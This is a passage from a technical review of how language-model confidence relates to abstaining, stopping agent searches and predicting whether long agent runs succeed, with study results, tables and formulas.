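Mallappa also simulated stopping chains early. For each problem, four chains ran to the end and set the baseline. Any of the other twelve could be stopped early, and stopped chains were left out of the vote. On MATH-500, with half the compute of 16 full chains, sampling fewer chains gave 90.0% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for the best early-stopping rule. With 70% of the compute, it gave 90.8%, compared with 88.7% for DeepConf's 2,048-token window. On GSM8K, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other when using 40% to 70% of the compute. The tests used 200 and 300 problems, so differences below about one point could be chance.

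MATH-500 also left almost no room to improve on majority voting. The majority vote of the 16 chains was right on 92.0% of the problems, and at least one chain was right on 92.5%, so perfect selection could have added only 0.5 percentage points. On GSM8K the same two figures were 91.0% and 98.0%, which left more room, but no score consistently improved the vote there either.

Results from one small model are enough to show that a length effect can be mistaken for a confidence effect, and the argument about minimums applies to any model whose confidence drifts slowly. These results can't show that DeepConf fails with the models of 8 to 120 billion parameters that Fu and colleagues tested, on harder problems and with up to 512 chains. Fu and colleagues' own results suggest that the minimum is not the whole explanation, because scoring chains by their last 2,048 tokens, which involves no minimum,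 gave nearly the same average accuracy as scoring them by their lowest window (84.5% against 84.4%). The confidence of those last tokens could still depend on length in some other way, so the larger models need the same test.

Chain length can't always replace confidence either. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* cites AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for chain length in reasoning models. It reproduces these results on multiple-choice questions but disputes that they generalise. Anyone considering DeepConf for a particular model and task can compare it, using the same total number of tokens, with preferring shorter chains and with an ordinary majority vote over fewer chains.

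## Whether models act on their own confidence

In most of the methods described so far, software outside the model compares a score with a threshold. A model can also make the decision itself, by declining to answer or ending its search. Two 2026 studies seem to give conflicting results on how well models do this. In one, models declined more often when their confidence was low. In the other, agents kept using a search tool after judging nearly all its results useless.

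### Declining to answer a single question

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen3-Next-80B in four phases. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. In Phase 1, the models had to pick one option and could not abstain. The researchers recorded the temperature-scaled probability of the chosen option and, in a separate prompt, asked each model to rate its answer with one of ten phrases. Because the models could not abstain in this phase, the possibility of abstaining can't have influenced either measure.

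Phase 2 repeated the questions and added the option to abstain as a fifth choice. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question had one. The threshold in the table is the confidence at which a curve fitted to the model's choices gives a 50% probability of abstaining.

| Model | Accuracy without the option to abstain | Share of questions abstained on | Accuracy on the rest | Estimated threshold |
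|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

The accuracies on the remaining questions are calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers, although its text gives 60.5% for Gemma and 73.1% for Qwen. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the results cover only models that abstain more often when given the option.

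GPT-4o behaved as if it had a confidence threshold of about 77%, but its abstention rate fell only gradually as confidence rose. On a curve with that midpoint and the fitted slope, it would abstain 73% of the time at 57% confidence and still 27% of the time at 97%. The midpoint is also uncertain. It is $2.746/4.871 \approx 56\%$ in the regression on confidence alone, and 77% only in the one with all the other predictors. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, topic and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text.

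Abstaining improved GPT-4o's accuracy on answered questions by only 5.4 percentage points. Out of 1,000 questions, it gave 337 fewer right answers and 229 fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Software that used GPT-4o's token probabilities could probably have chosen better which questions to answer. Those probabilities had an AUROC of 0.746 on these questions. If the scores of right and wrong answers were normally distributed with equal variance, keeping the highest-scoring 43.4% of answers, the same share that GPT-4o gave, would result in an accuracy of about 82%.

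### Changing the confidence and the threshold

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't show that one causes the other. In Phase 3, the researchers therefore steered Gemma 3 27B. They ranked its right answers from Phase 2 by the margin of the best real option over abstaining:

$$m = \max(p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4) - p_5.$$

Here $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the temperature-scaled probabilities of the four answers, and $p_5$ is that of the fifth option. The steering vector is the average activations for 25 answers with a large margin minus the average for 25 with a small one. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. Subtracting the vector at full strength raised this to 66.5%, and adding it lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the answered questions changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%, so steering mainly changed how many questions Gemma answered.

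This is good evidence that the vector controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence. The software always picked the most probable option, so Gemma abstained exactly when $m$ was below zero. A vector built from differences in $m$ may therefore partly represent the tendency to abstain. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options, but they measure that shift by the change in $m$, so the analysis has the same problem. Using a vector built from Phase 1, before the models could abstain, would be a cleaner test.

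In Phase 4, the prompt stated the threshold. It told the model to estimate silently the probability that its answer was right, and to answer only if this was above $T$%, with $T$ running from 0 to 100. GPT-4o abstained more often as $T$ rose, but it was more cautious than the instruction required. At a confidence of $C$%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

$$T = 1.80\,C - 97.6.$$

At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of about 46%, whereas a model that followed the instruction literally would keep answering until the threshold reached 80%. Accuracy on answered questions rose by only about one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the threshold.

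The first wording of this instruction had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on about a third above that. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. They used the most effective one for the main experiment, so Gemma's results show how it can behave with a well-chosen prompt.

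Stated confidence also predicted abstention after the researchers controlled for token probability. This held for all four models, although stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROCs of 0.533 to 0.604, compared with 0.631 to 0.746). The researchers suggest that a second, evaluative signal contributes to a model's decision whether to abstain. But two noisy measurements of a single signal would also each improve the prediction, so the result doesn't show whether there are one or two signals. The researchers also trained a probe to detect right answers in Gemma's activations, but it added nothing to the prediction of abstention once they controlled for both confidence measures.

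### How often current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a newer test, *AA-Omniscience*, that also lets models decline to answer. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and gives one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining, according to their firm's launch announcement (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). All but three of the models tested at the time were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

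The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported this rate as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October version of the test, gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Two months earlier, its *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so those two figures are not strictly comparable with the newer ones.

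Higher accuracy doesn't make a model guess less. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. It doesn't get 21% of the questions right, and its hallucination rate, the share of those that it answers wrongly, is about 57% (12/21). LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has a rate of 8%.

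A high rate doesn't prove that a model ignores its confidence. Under this scoring, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Suppose a model is 60% confident in its answer to each of 100 questions, and 60 of those answers are right. It scores best by answering every question, but because it gets 40 wrong and never abstains, its hallucination rate is 100%, even though it has used its confidence perfectly. A model can also answer when it should abstain because its confidence in a wrong answer is too high. The gap between 59% and 4% does show how much leading models differ in their willingness to decline.

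### Search agents with a failing tool

Agents face the decision repeatedly. In October 2026, Zhang, Wan and colleagues studied it in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* by making a search tool fail on purpose. Each agent had to answer a HotpotQA question from a collection of ten paragraphs. It could take up to eight actions, each of which was to search the collection, look up a keyword, or finish with an answer. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's collection. In some runs the tool always failed. In others it worked throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or broke down from the third result on. The overall success rate averages these six situations, so neither giving up at once nor searching to the end is always right.

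Before each further action, the software asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, whether the last result was useful or useless. The software left this exchange out of the agent's own conversation. The study reports that six of its seven agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. It leaves out the seventh, Claude Sonnet 5, because the software didn't save most of that model's judgments. When a search first returned a paragraph needed for the answer, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 called it useful 77% to 98% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time, so these models were not simply calling everything useless. Search-R1, a 7B agent that its developers had trained to search, also called 89% of the working tool's results useless, so its judgments carry little information.

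The agents rarely acted on these judgments. After five useless results in a row from a tool that always failed, Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292 questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1 of 282, Qwen2.5-7B answered 3 of 122, Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284. When the software forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

The agents might have kept searching because they expected the tool to recover. Zhang and colleagues asked the three smaller Qwen and Llama models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, which is consistent with this explanation. But Llama 3.1 8B estimated at 595 points that answering was the better choice, and it answered at only 32 of them.

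### Stopping on evidence or by the clock

An agent that stops after many useless results may be responding to those results, or it may simply be stopping late. If the tool fails from the start, the number of useless results in a row equals the number of results so far, so the two explanations predict the same behaviour. Zhang and colleagues separate them by comparing histories of the same length. In one kind, the agent judged every result useless. In the other, it judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The time-matched contrast is the difference in how often it answers next:

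$$\Delta = \sum_{t=3}^{6} w_t\,\bigl[P(\text{answer} \mid t,\ \text{all useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid t,\ \text{an earlier one useful})\bigr].$$

Here $t$ is the number of results so far, and the weights $w_t$ favour steps with many histories of both kinds.

An agent that always answers after five results does so in both kinds of history, so $\Delta$ is 0. An agent that answers after five useless results in a row will answer if all five were useless. If the second was useful, it has seen only three useless results in a row and continues, so $\Delta$ is positive. In a simulation, an agent that always answered at its sixth action scored +0.50 on the simpler comparison between long and short runs of failures, but 0 on $\Delta$.

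A negative $\Delta$ is harder to interpret, because an agent that has found something useful may have good reason to answer. A second analysis therefore estimated the effect of each additional useless result separately from the effect of earlier useful ones. In the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, another useless result barely changed the probability of answering, lowering it by 0.01 to 0.02.

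### What the agents did when told more

Zhang and colleagues then added information to the prompt. Each cell in the table gives the overall success rate, followed by $\Delta$.

| Addition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% / −0.11 | 26.3% / −0.02 | 44.8% / −0.06 | 50.9% / −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 21.3% / −0.16 | 26.9% / −0.19 | 42.3% / −0.32 | 51.7% / +0.01 |
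| Permission and a stated budget | 32.8% / −0.18 | 31.2% / −0.10 | 46.4% / −0.20 | 58.1% / 0.00 |
| Permission and a stated stopping rule | 20.6% / −0.31 | 26.7% / +0.09 | 43.9% / −0.18 | 52.6% / +0.08 |
| Running count of useless results | 36.0% / −0.24 | 26.6% / −0.14 | 42.6% / −0.15 | not tested |
| Answer forced after five useless results | 23.7% / +0.33 | 32.8% / +0.37 | 47.4% / +0.33 | 57.2% / +0.33 |

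Allowing Qwen3-8B to answer from memory made it stop too soon. When the tool was going to recover after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions.

Under the stated budget, agents were told that they had eight actions and that an unanswered question counted as wrong. This raised success in all four models, but the three smaller ones mostly waited until the deadline to answer. With a tool that always failed, they gave 51% to 79% of their answers at the last action. Doubling the budget to 16 actions moved the median answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Tool calls roughly doubled, and success did not improve.

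Telling the agents to answer after five useless results in a row worked only partly for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B and not at all for the other two models. Adding a running count of useless results in a row to the conversation at every step didn't make the agents use it to decide when to stop. Qwen2.5-7B did better with this count than with any other prompt, but only because it answered early regardless of the evidence.

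Reasoning at length before each action didn't solve the problem. When the tool was failing, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions in its reasoning mode, compared with 11% without reasoning. But in reasoning mode it answered from memory about as often when the tool was about to recover, and its $\Delta$ was +0.01.

### Forcing an answer

The harness can also decide when to stop, instead of the model. In the last row of the table, it counts the useless judgments and, after five in a row, blocks every action except answering. This makes $\Delta$ positive by construction, so the other results are more informative. Success rose in all four models, and the median stopping point for Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen3 models stayed at the sixth action when the budget doubled. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. About two thirds of that gain came from the tool that always failed,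 where Haiku had never succeeded alone and now got 38.0% right. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 63.2% to 65.3%, but on only 100 questions, so this could be chance.

Part of the benefit comes from making the model answer before it runs out of actions, which counts as a failure. When the researchers gave the rule random judgments with the usual share of "useless", it still produced 3.4 of the 4.5 points gained by Qwen2.5-7B and 3.5 of the 6.4 gained by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.5 of the 2.6 gained by Qwen3-8B.

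Forcing an answer also isn't always the best way to stop. Claude Haiku 4.5's forced answers were right 114 times and wrong 170 times. If the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about two thirds of the reward for a right one, the harness should end the search and hand the question to a person.

The limit of five needs tuning too. Zhang and colleagues chose it for tools that recover after at most three failures. When the tool recovered after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0% to 19.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%. The separate judgments also add three to five short model calls per question. For three of the four open models in the table, searching the agent's own reasoning for keywords worked about as well without those calls. It didn't work for Qwen2.5-7B, which seldom wrote down a judgment.

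### Why the two studies differ

The disagreement is partly about what a model does instead of answering. In both studies, models often withheld an answer when they had reason for doubt. The multiple-choice prompt let them abstain, while the search agents could only search again. Judging a search result useless is also different from doubting an answer, but it can lower an agent's confidence in its answer, which would make the agent less willing to answer and so prolong the search. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B kept searching even where it rated its chances higher if it answered.

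Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents a slower backup tool that always worked, which helped some of them. When the main tool failed every time, Qwen3-32B switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, but Llama 3.1 8B did so on only 17%. The two Qwen3 models typically switched after the first useless result, so they were reacting to a single judgment rather than combining several.

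That fits another difference between the studies. In the multiple-choice test, the model chooses a single token to either abstain or give one of four answers, while a search agent has to combine judgments from several steps into one decision. Showing the agent the count didn't help, so losing count doesn't explain its failure. The agent seems to have more trouble turning the count into an action.

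Wording may also matter. Gemma ignored one version of the threshold instruction but followed most of the paraphrases. The search agents received only one version of the stopping rule, and some of them might follow a better-worded one.

The contrast may be less sharp than it looks, because no model took part in both studies and the abstention study excluded the one model that hardly ever abstained. Model size alone probably doesn't explain the contrast, since Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept searching almost as persistently as the small models. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose unprompted stopping partly followed the evidence, but it still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the forced-answer rule would have applied. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same models an explicit option to give up, both on single questions and at every step of a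 search.

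## Deciding when an agent should stop during a long task

A harness that ends an agent's run early needs an estimate of the probability that the whole task will succeed, which can be much lower than the agent's confidence in any single step. If a task requires 20 independent steps to all succeed, and each has a 97% chance of success, the agent completes the task with probability $0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$. It would fail nearly half of such tasks even if its confidence in each step were perfectly calibrated.

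### From single steps to the whole run

Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for steps and for runs. Let $Y_t$ be 1 if step $t$ achieves its own goal, and let $c_t$ be the confidence in that step. Let $Y$ be 1 if the whole task succeeds, and let $\hat R(h_t)$ be an estimate of that chance from the history $h_t$, which is everything that has happened up to step $t$. The two conditions are

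$$P(Y_t = 1 \mid c_t = p) = p \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\bigl(Y = 1 \mid \hat R(h_t) = r\bigr) = r.$$

The run-level condition has to hold separately at each step, among the runs that reach it. Suppose an agent always estimates a 60% chance of success, but 80% of the runs that reach step 5 succeed and only 40% of those that reach step 40 do. If an evaluation pools equal numbers of estimates from both steps, the agent looks calibrated, even though its estimates are 20 percentage points too high at step 40, where calibration matters most for a stopping rule. Lin and colleagues found similar overconfidence late in real runs of up to 50 steps.

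Multiplying the step confidences gives the right answer only in special cases. Lin and colleagues show this with two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% is a calibrated confidence for both, and the product is 25%. If both steps succeed on heads, the run actually succeeds 50% of the time. If one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. In general, for two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$,

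$$P(Y_1 = Y_2 = 1) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If an agent takes 20 steps and each is correct 97% of the time, between 40% and 97% of runs succeed, depending on how the errors are spread across runs. The success rate is 97% if all the errors fall in the same 3% of runs. It drops to 40% if no run has more than one error, because the errors then affect 60% of runs.

Multiplying the success probabilities of each step gives the exact probability that a run succeeds only if each one is conditional on all earlier steps having succeeded. Suppose the first step of a 20-step run succeeds 97% of the time, and each later step succeeds 99% of the time if all earlier steps did. The run then succeeds with probability $0.97 \times 0.99^{19} \approx 0.80$. The later steps may still average only 97% over all runs, because errors cluster in runs that have already gone wrong, and multiplying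 those averages would give $0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$. Lin and colleagues measured such clustering on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the average success rates underestimated how many runs were still free of errors. An agent's stated confidences are often too high, which raises their product, so the two errors can partly cancel.

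Real agents can rerun a failed command or correct a file, but all these products are calculated as if one failed step ruins the task. If the agent in the first example notices 80% of its failed steps and gets one more try at each, each step succeeds with probability $0.97 + 0.03 \times 0.8 \times 0.97 \approx 0.993$, and the task succeeds 87% of the time instead of 54%. A harness therefore needs an estimate tested against the outcomes of whole runs.

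### Forecasts on coding tasks

The obvious way to get such an estimate is to ask a model for one. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that require changes to about four files on average. After an agent finished its changes, a second agent built on the same model inspected them and estimated the probability that they solved the task. The researchers asked for this estimate in an ordinary review, and in a fault-finding review they also told the second agent to look for problems first.

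| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted success, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted success, fault-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC, ordinary → fault-finding | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.64 |
| Brier score, fault-finding review | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score for always stating the actual success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

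Ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the failed solutions a success probability of at least 70%, while fault-finding reviewers did so for 45%. One of the failed solutions was a one-line change meant to make a library website return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer judged the change plausible and gave it 85%. The fault-finding reviewer found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

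Much of the improvement came from lowering the estimates for successful and failed work alike. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the fault-finding prompt lowered the estimate by 11 points for successful work and 12 for failed work, so it did almost nothing to separate the two. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates cut their ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for fault-finding. Their AUROC was only 0.58, so the rescaled estimates were probably all close to 35%. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt lowered the estimates more for failed work than for successful work, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. None of the three models met the standard in the last row of the table, although it is a low one.

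The reviewers could read the code but not run it. An agent that can run good tests has better evidence than its own opinion, so these results mainly apply to work that has no such tests. The models are also several releases old. Still, an engineer who automatically accepted work above 70% confidence would have accepted a lot of broken code.

A model's preference for its own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex was more confident in its own solutions (74% on average) than in Gemini's (51%), but Gemini was also more confident in GPT's solutions (91%) than in its own (72%).

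### Confidence partway through a run

By the time a reviewer sees the finished work, most of the cost is already spent. Stopping early saves money only if confidence distinguishes good runs from bad ones before the end. Kaddour and colleagues therefore also showed reviewers the first 25%, 50% and 75% of each run:

| | Average estimate at 25% / 50% / 75% | AUROC at 25% / 50% / 75% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% / 63% / 47% | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.53 |
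| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% / 80% / 67% | 0.49 / 0.64 / 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% / 37% / 17% | 0.62 / 0.52 / 0.52 |

The estimates fell during both successful and failed runs. Claude's dropped by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 in runs that failed. A rule that stopped a run when confidence fell sharply would have ended slightly more of the successful runs than of the failed ones.

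*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) studied longer runs. Its agents answered hard research questions by searching the web and reading pages, with up to 80 tool calls per question. The questions came from BrowseComp, which asks for obscure facts, from its Chinese counterpart, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The agents used five open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, and stated their confidence at every step.

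At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, stated confidence and four scores based on token probabilities all had AUROCs of 0.60 or lower, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining the five scores in a trained classifier didn't help.

Average confidence halfway through the runs was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. This gap doesn't necessarily show overconfidence, because the prompt for each tool call in the main experiment asked how likely that call was to find useful information. A search can be useful in a run that ends with a wrong answer, so both figures could be accurate. There is stronger evidence that confidence was poor at ranking successful runs above failed ones. With Qwen3.5-122B, Li and colleagues also asked, in two different ways, for the probability that the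 agent would eventually answer correctly, and the AUROC again stayed low until near the end.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the agent changing direction during its search. In one run, the agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for ambassadors, then for Nobel laureates, then for both together, and its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. The combined search led it to Francis Bartels, the right answer, and its confidence rose to 95%. Its early confidence figures applied to searches it later abandoned. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, and the average was 8.5 per run.

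Confidence became more informative after the agent's last change of direction. For GLM-4.7 on the hardest BrowseComp questions, the AUROC of confidence rose from 0.49 one step before the change to 0.74 five steps after it, and the rise was similar on easier questions. Timing may account for part of this, since the later step is also closer to the answer. A harness couldn't use the pattern directly, because the last change can't be identified until the run is over.

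Stopping too early loses many right answers. On average, 62% of the runs failed. Of 100 such runs, a rule that stopped every run with confidence below 80% at the halfway point would end about 57, including about 18 that would have produced a right answer, nearly half of the 38 successes. Waiting until the end and rejecting answers with confidence below 90% would catch about 47 of the 62 failures and lose only about six right answers. These counts are approximate because they combine averages over models and question sets.

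A harness also can't detect when a run is halfway through. Both studies measured progress as a share of each run's final length, which is known only after the run ends. A check at step 20 would come near the end of some runs and near the beginning of others.

### Reflect during the run or restart after it

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) proposes using low confidence during the run to trigger reflection instead of stopping. At each step, the agent states its confidence and explains its doubts. If the confidence is below a threshold, usually set at 80% or higher, the software feeds the explanation back and has the model propose several new actions. The software then chooses one by combining the stated confidence with how often the model proposed the same action. If the result is still below the threshold, the software adds the older parts of the history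 and repeats the process.

Li and colleagues compared this with a simpler policy in which every run finishes, and if the final confidence is below 90%, the agent starts again and is told that its previous answer was probably wrong. With up to ten attempts, restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models they tested and on all three question sets. They did not test restarting at random, so some of the gain may come just from having several attempts.

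Early confidence may be more useful when actions leave lasting changes. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out with typed commands, three models' confidence halfway through had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. Li and colleagues point out that an agent can drop a line of search without consequences, but its changes to files remain. Agents changed direction about twice per run on TerminalBench, compared with 8.5 times on BrowseComp. Kaddour and colleagues got worse results on coding tasks, perhaps because their reviewers couldn't run anything, while the TerminalBench agents saw the output of every command.

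Partway through a task, an agent's behavior may be a better guide to whether it should stop than its stated confidence. Li and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.1, look for repeated failed searches in GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs. Halfway through a run, this predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. At the end, stated confidence was the better predictor, with 0.93 against 0.81. These results come from one pair of models on one set of questions. Longer runs also have more opportunities for failed searches, so a simple step count might provide some of the same information.

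### Combining step scores

A run produces a score at every step, and software has to turn them into one number. Consider a run of ten steps in which nine have a confidence of 0.95 and an early one has 0.40, and a second run of 30 steps, all at 0.95:

| Rule | Ten steps, one doubtful | Thirty steps, none doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.95 |
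| Product | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Geometric mean | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Using the last value leaves out the doubtful step, which is right only if the agent has since corrected the error. Averaging reduces that step's effect, more so in longer runs. The minimum stays low even after a correction. The product is lower for the second run than for the first merely because the second run is longer. Taking the $T$-th root of a product of $T$ values gives the geometric mean, which removes this effect of length.

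In Li and colleagues' research tasks, the last stated confidence ranked finished runs better than the average or the minimum. Its mean AUROC over 15 combinations of model and question set was 0.84, compared with 0.71 for the average and 0.69 for the minimum. In Zhang, Choubey and colleagues' results for an ordinary agent on ALFWorld, the minimum had the lowest ECE, at 0.255, compared with 0.286 for the average and 0.306 for the last value. But the minimum can never be higher than the other two, so it lowers an overconfident agent's ECE even if it doesn't distinguish failures from successes.

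Multiplying the scores can produce a high AUROC even when the confidences are uninformative. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, replaced GPT-5.1's stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplied those. He also tried using one divided by the number of steps as the score. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC over three ways of prompting for confidence, on ALFWorld, the simulated online shop WebShop, and REAL, which simulates 11 websites.

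| Score | ALFWorld | WebShop | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of real confidences | 0.900–0.962 | 0.781–0.879 | 0.455–0.657 |
| Product of random numbers | 0.916–0.944 | 0.712–0.814 | 0.395–0.540 |
| One divided by the number of steps | 0.957–0.991 | 0.735–0.835 | 0.375–0.529 |

On ALFWorld, the step count alone outperformed the real confidences under all three prompts. Failed runs there are longer than successful ones, and multiplying by another confidence below 1 at each step makes the product smaller, so the product mostly measures run length. On WebShop, the real confidences added a little beyond the step count.

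Matsnev's formula defines the product as a geometric mean, but his results fit only a plain product. The geometric mean of many random numbers stays near 0.37 however many there are, so it could not have ranked the runs by length. The random scores on ALFWorld also had an ECE of 0.565 under the simplest prompt, close to the agent's success rate of 57.5%. That match is expected if almost every score is close to zero, as a plain product of many random numbers would be. The geometric mean may therefore be a better rule than this test suggests.

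Length has now turned out to be the hidden cause of two scores, one of them DeepConf's token confidence. Lin and colleagues likewise found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

### Learning a score from the whole run

Instead of choosing one rule, an engineer can let labelled runs determine how much each part of the run should count. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, call their version Holistic Trajectory Calibration, or HTC. It summarises the token log-probabilities of a run in 48 numbers, called features, of four kinds. Some describe how confidence changes from step to step, and others how much it varies within a step. A third group covers the first and last steps, and the rest describe the run's structure, such as the number of steps and their lengths in tokens. A logistic regression then turns the features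 $x$ into a probability of success:

$$\hat R = \sigma(w^{\top}x + b).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in Platt scaling, and the weights $w$ and the shift $b$ are fitted to runs with known outcomes. One version of HTC keeps all 48 features, and another penalises large weights so that most weights become zero. A small model is suitable because labelled runs are expensive, so there are usually few to train on. With 100 to 400 runs on SimpleQA, HTC's errors were lower and varied less than those of neural networks trained on the raw sequence of log-probabilities.

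Zhang, Xiong and Wu tested HTC on eight benchmarks, with agents built on models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the runs had succeeded. Its verdicts matched those of human experts in 90% to 95% of the cases the experts checked. The table gives ECE and then AUROC for the version of HTC with fewer features.

| Score | SimpleQA | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
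|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.656 / 0.614 |
| Token probability, last step | 0.101 / 0.699 | 0.424 / 0.614 | 0.686 / 0.604 |
| Token probability, whole run | 0.110 / 0.692 | 0.414 / 0.649 | 0.685 / 0.551 |
| HTC | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

Much of the drop in ECE from 0.656 to 0.031 on Humanity's Last Exam probably comes from the shift $b$, which lets HTC learn that the agent usually fails. Zhang, Xiong and Wu compared HTC with temperature scaling, which still left an ECE of 0.436. As with the weak models in Shen's tests, temperature scaling can't lower a confidence above 50% to the roughly 10% that would be accurate on such hard questions. Platt scaling can, and would have been a fairer comparison. An agent that solves 10% of the questions would also match HTC's Brier score of 0.090 by always stating 10%.

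AUROC is a better measure of what the features add. HTC's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than that of the best of the three simple scores, a modest gain.

Which features matter depends on the task. On GPQA, most of the weight fell on the first and last steps, while on SimpleQA it was spread over changes between steps, variation within steps, and position. A regression trained on SimpleQA worked as well on the similar questions in HotpotQA as one trained on HotpotQA. On GPQA, its ECE was 0.304, three times that of a regression trained on GPQA. Moving from MMLU-Pro to Humanity's Last Exam preserved the ranking (AUROC stayed at 0.645) but worsened calibration (ECE rose to 0.504), presumably because the agents fail much more often on the harder test.

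A version trained on seven of the benchmarks and tested on the eighth, GAIA, which requires planning and tools, had an ECE of 0.118. A regression trained on GAIA itself had a worse ECE, 0.142, but ranked runs better (0.686 against 0.647). The version trained on the other seven benchmarks had a Brier score of 0.245, barely below the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%.

These tests score finished runs. HTC could compute the same features partway through a run, but given the results of Li and colleagues, they may not predict much at that point. HTC also requires access to token probabilities.

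### An agent with two thresholds

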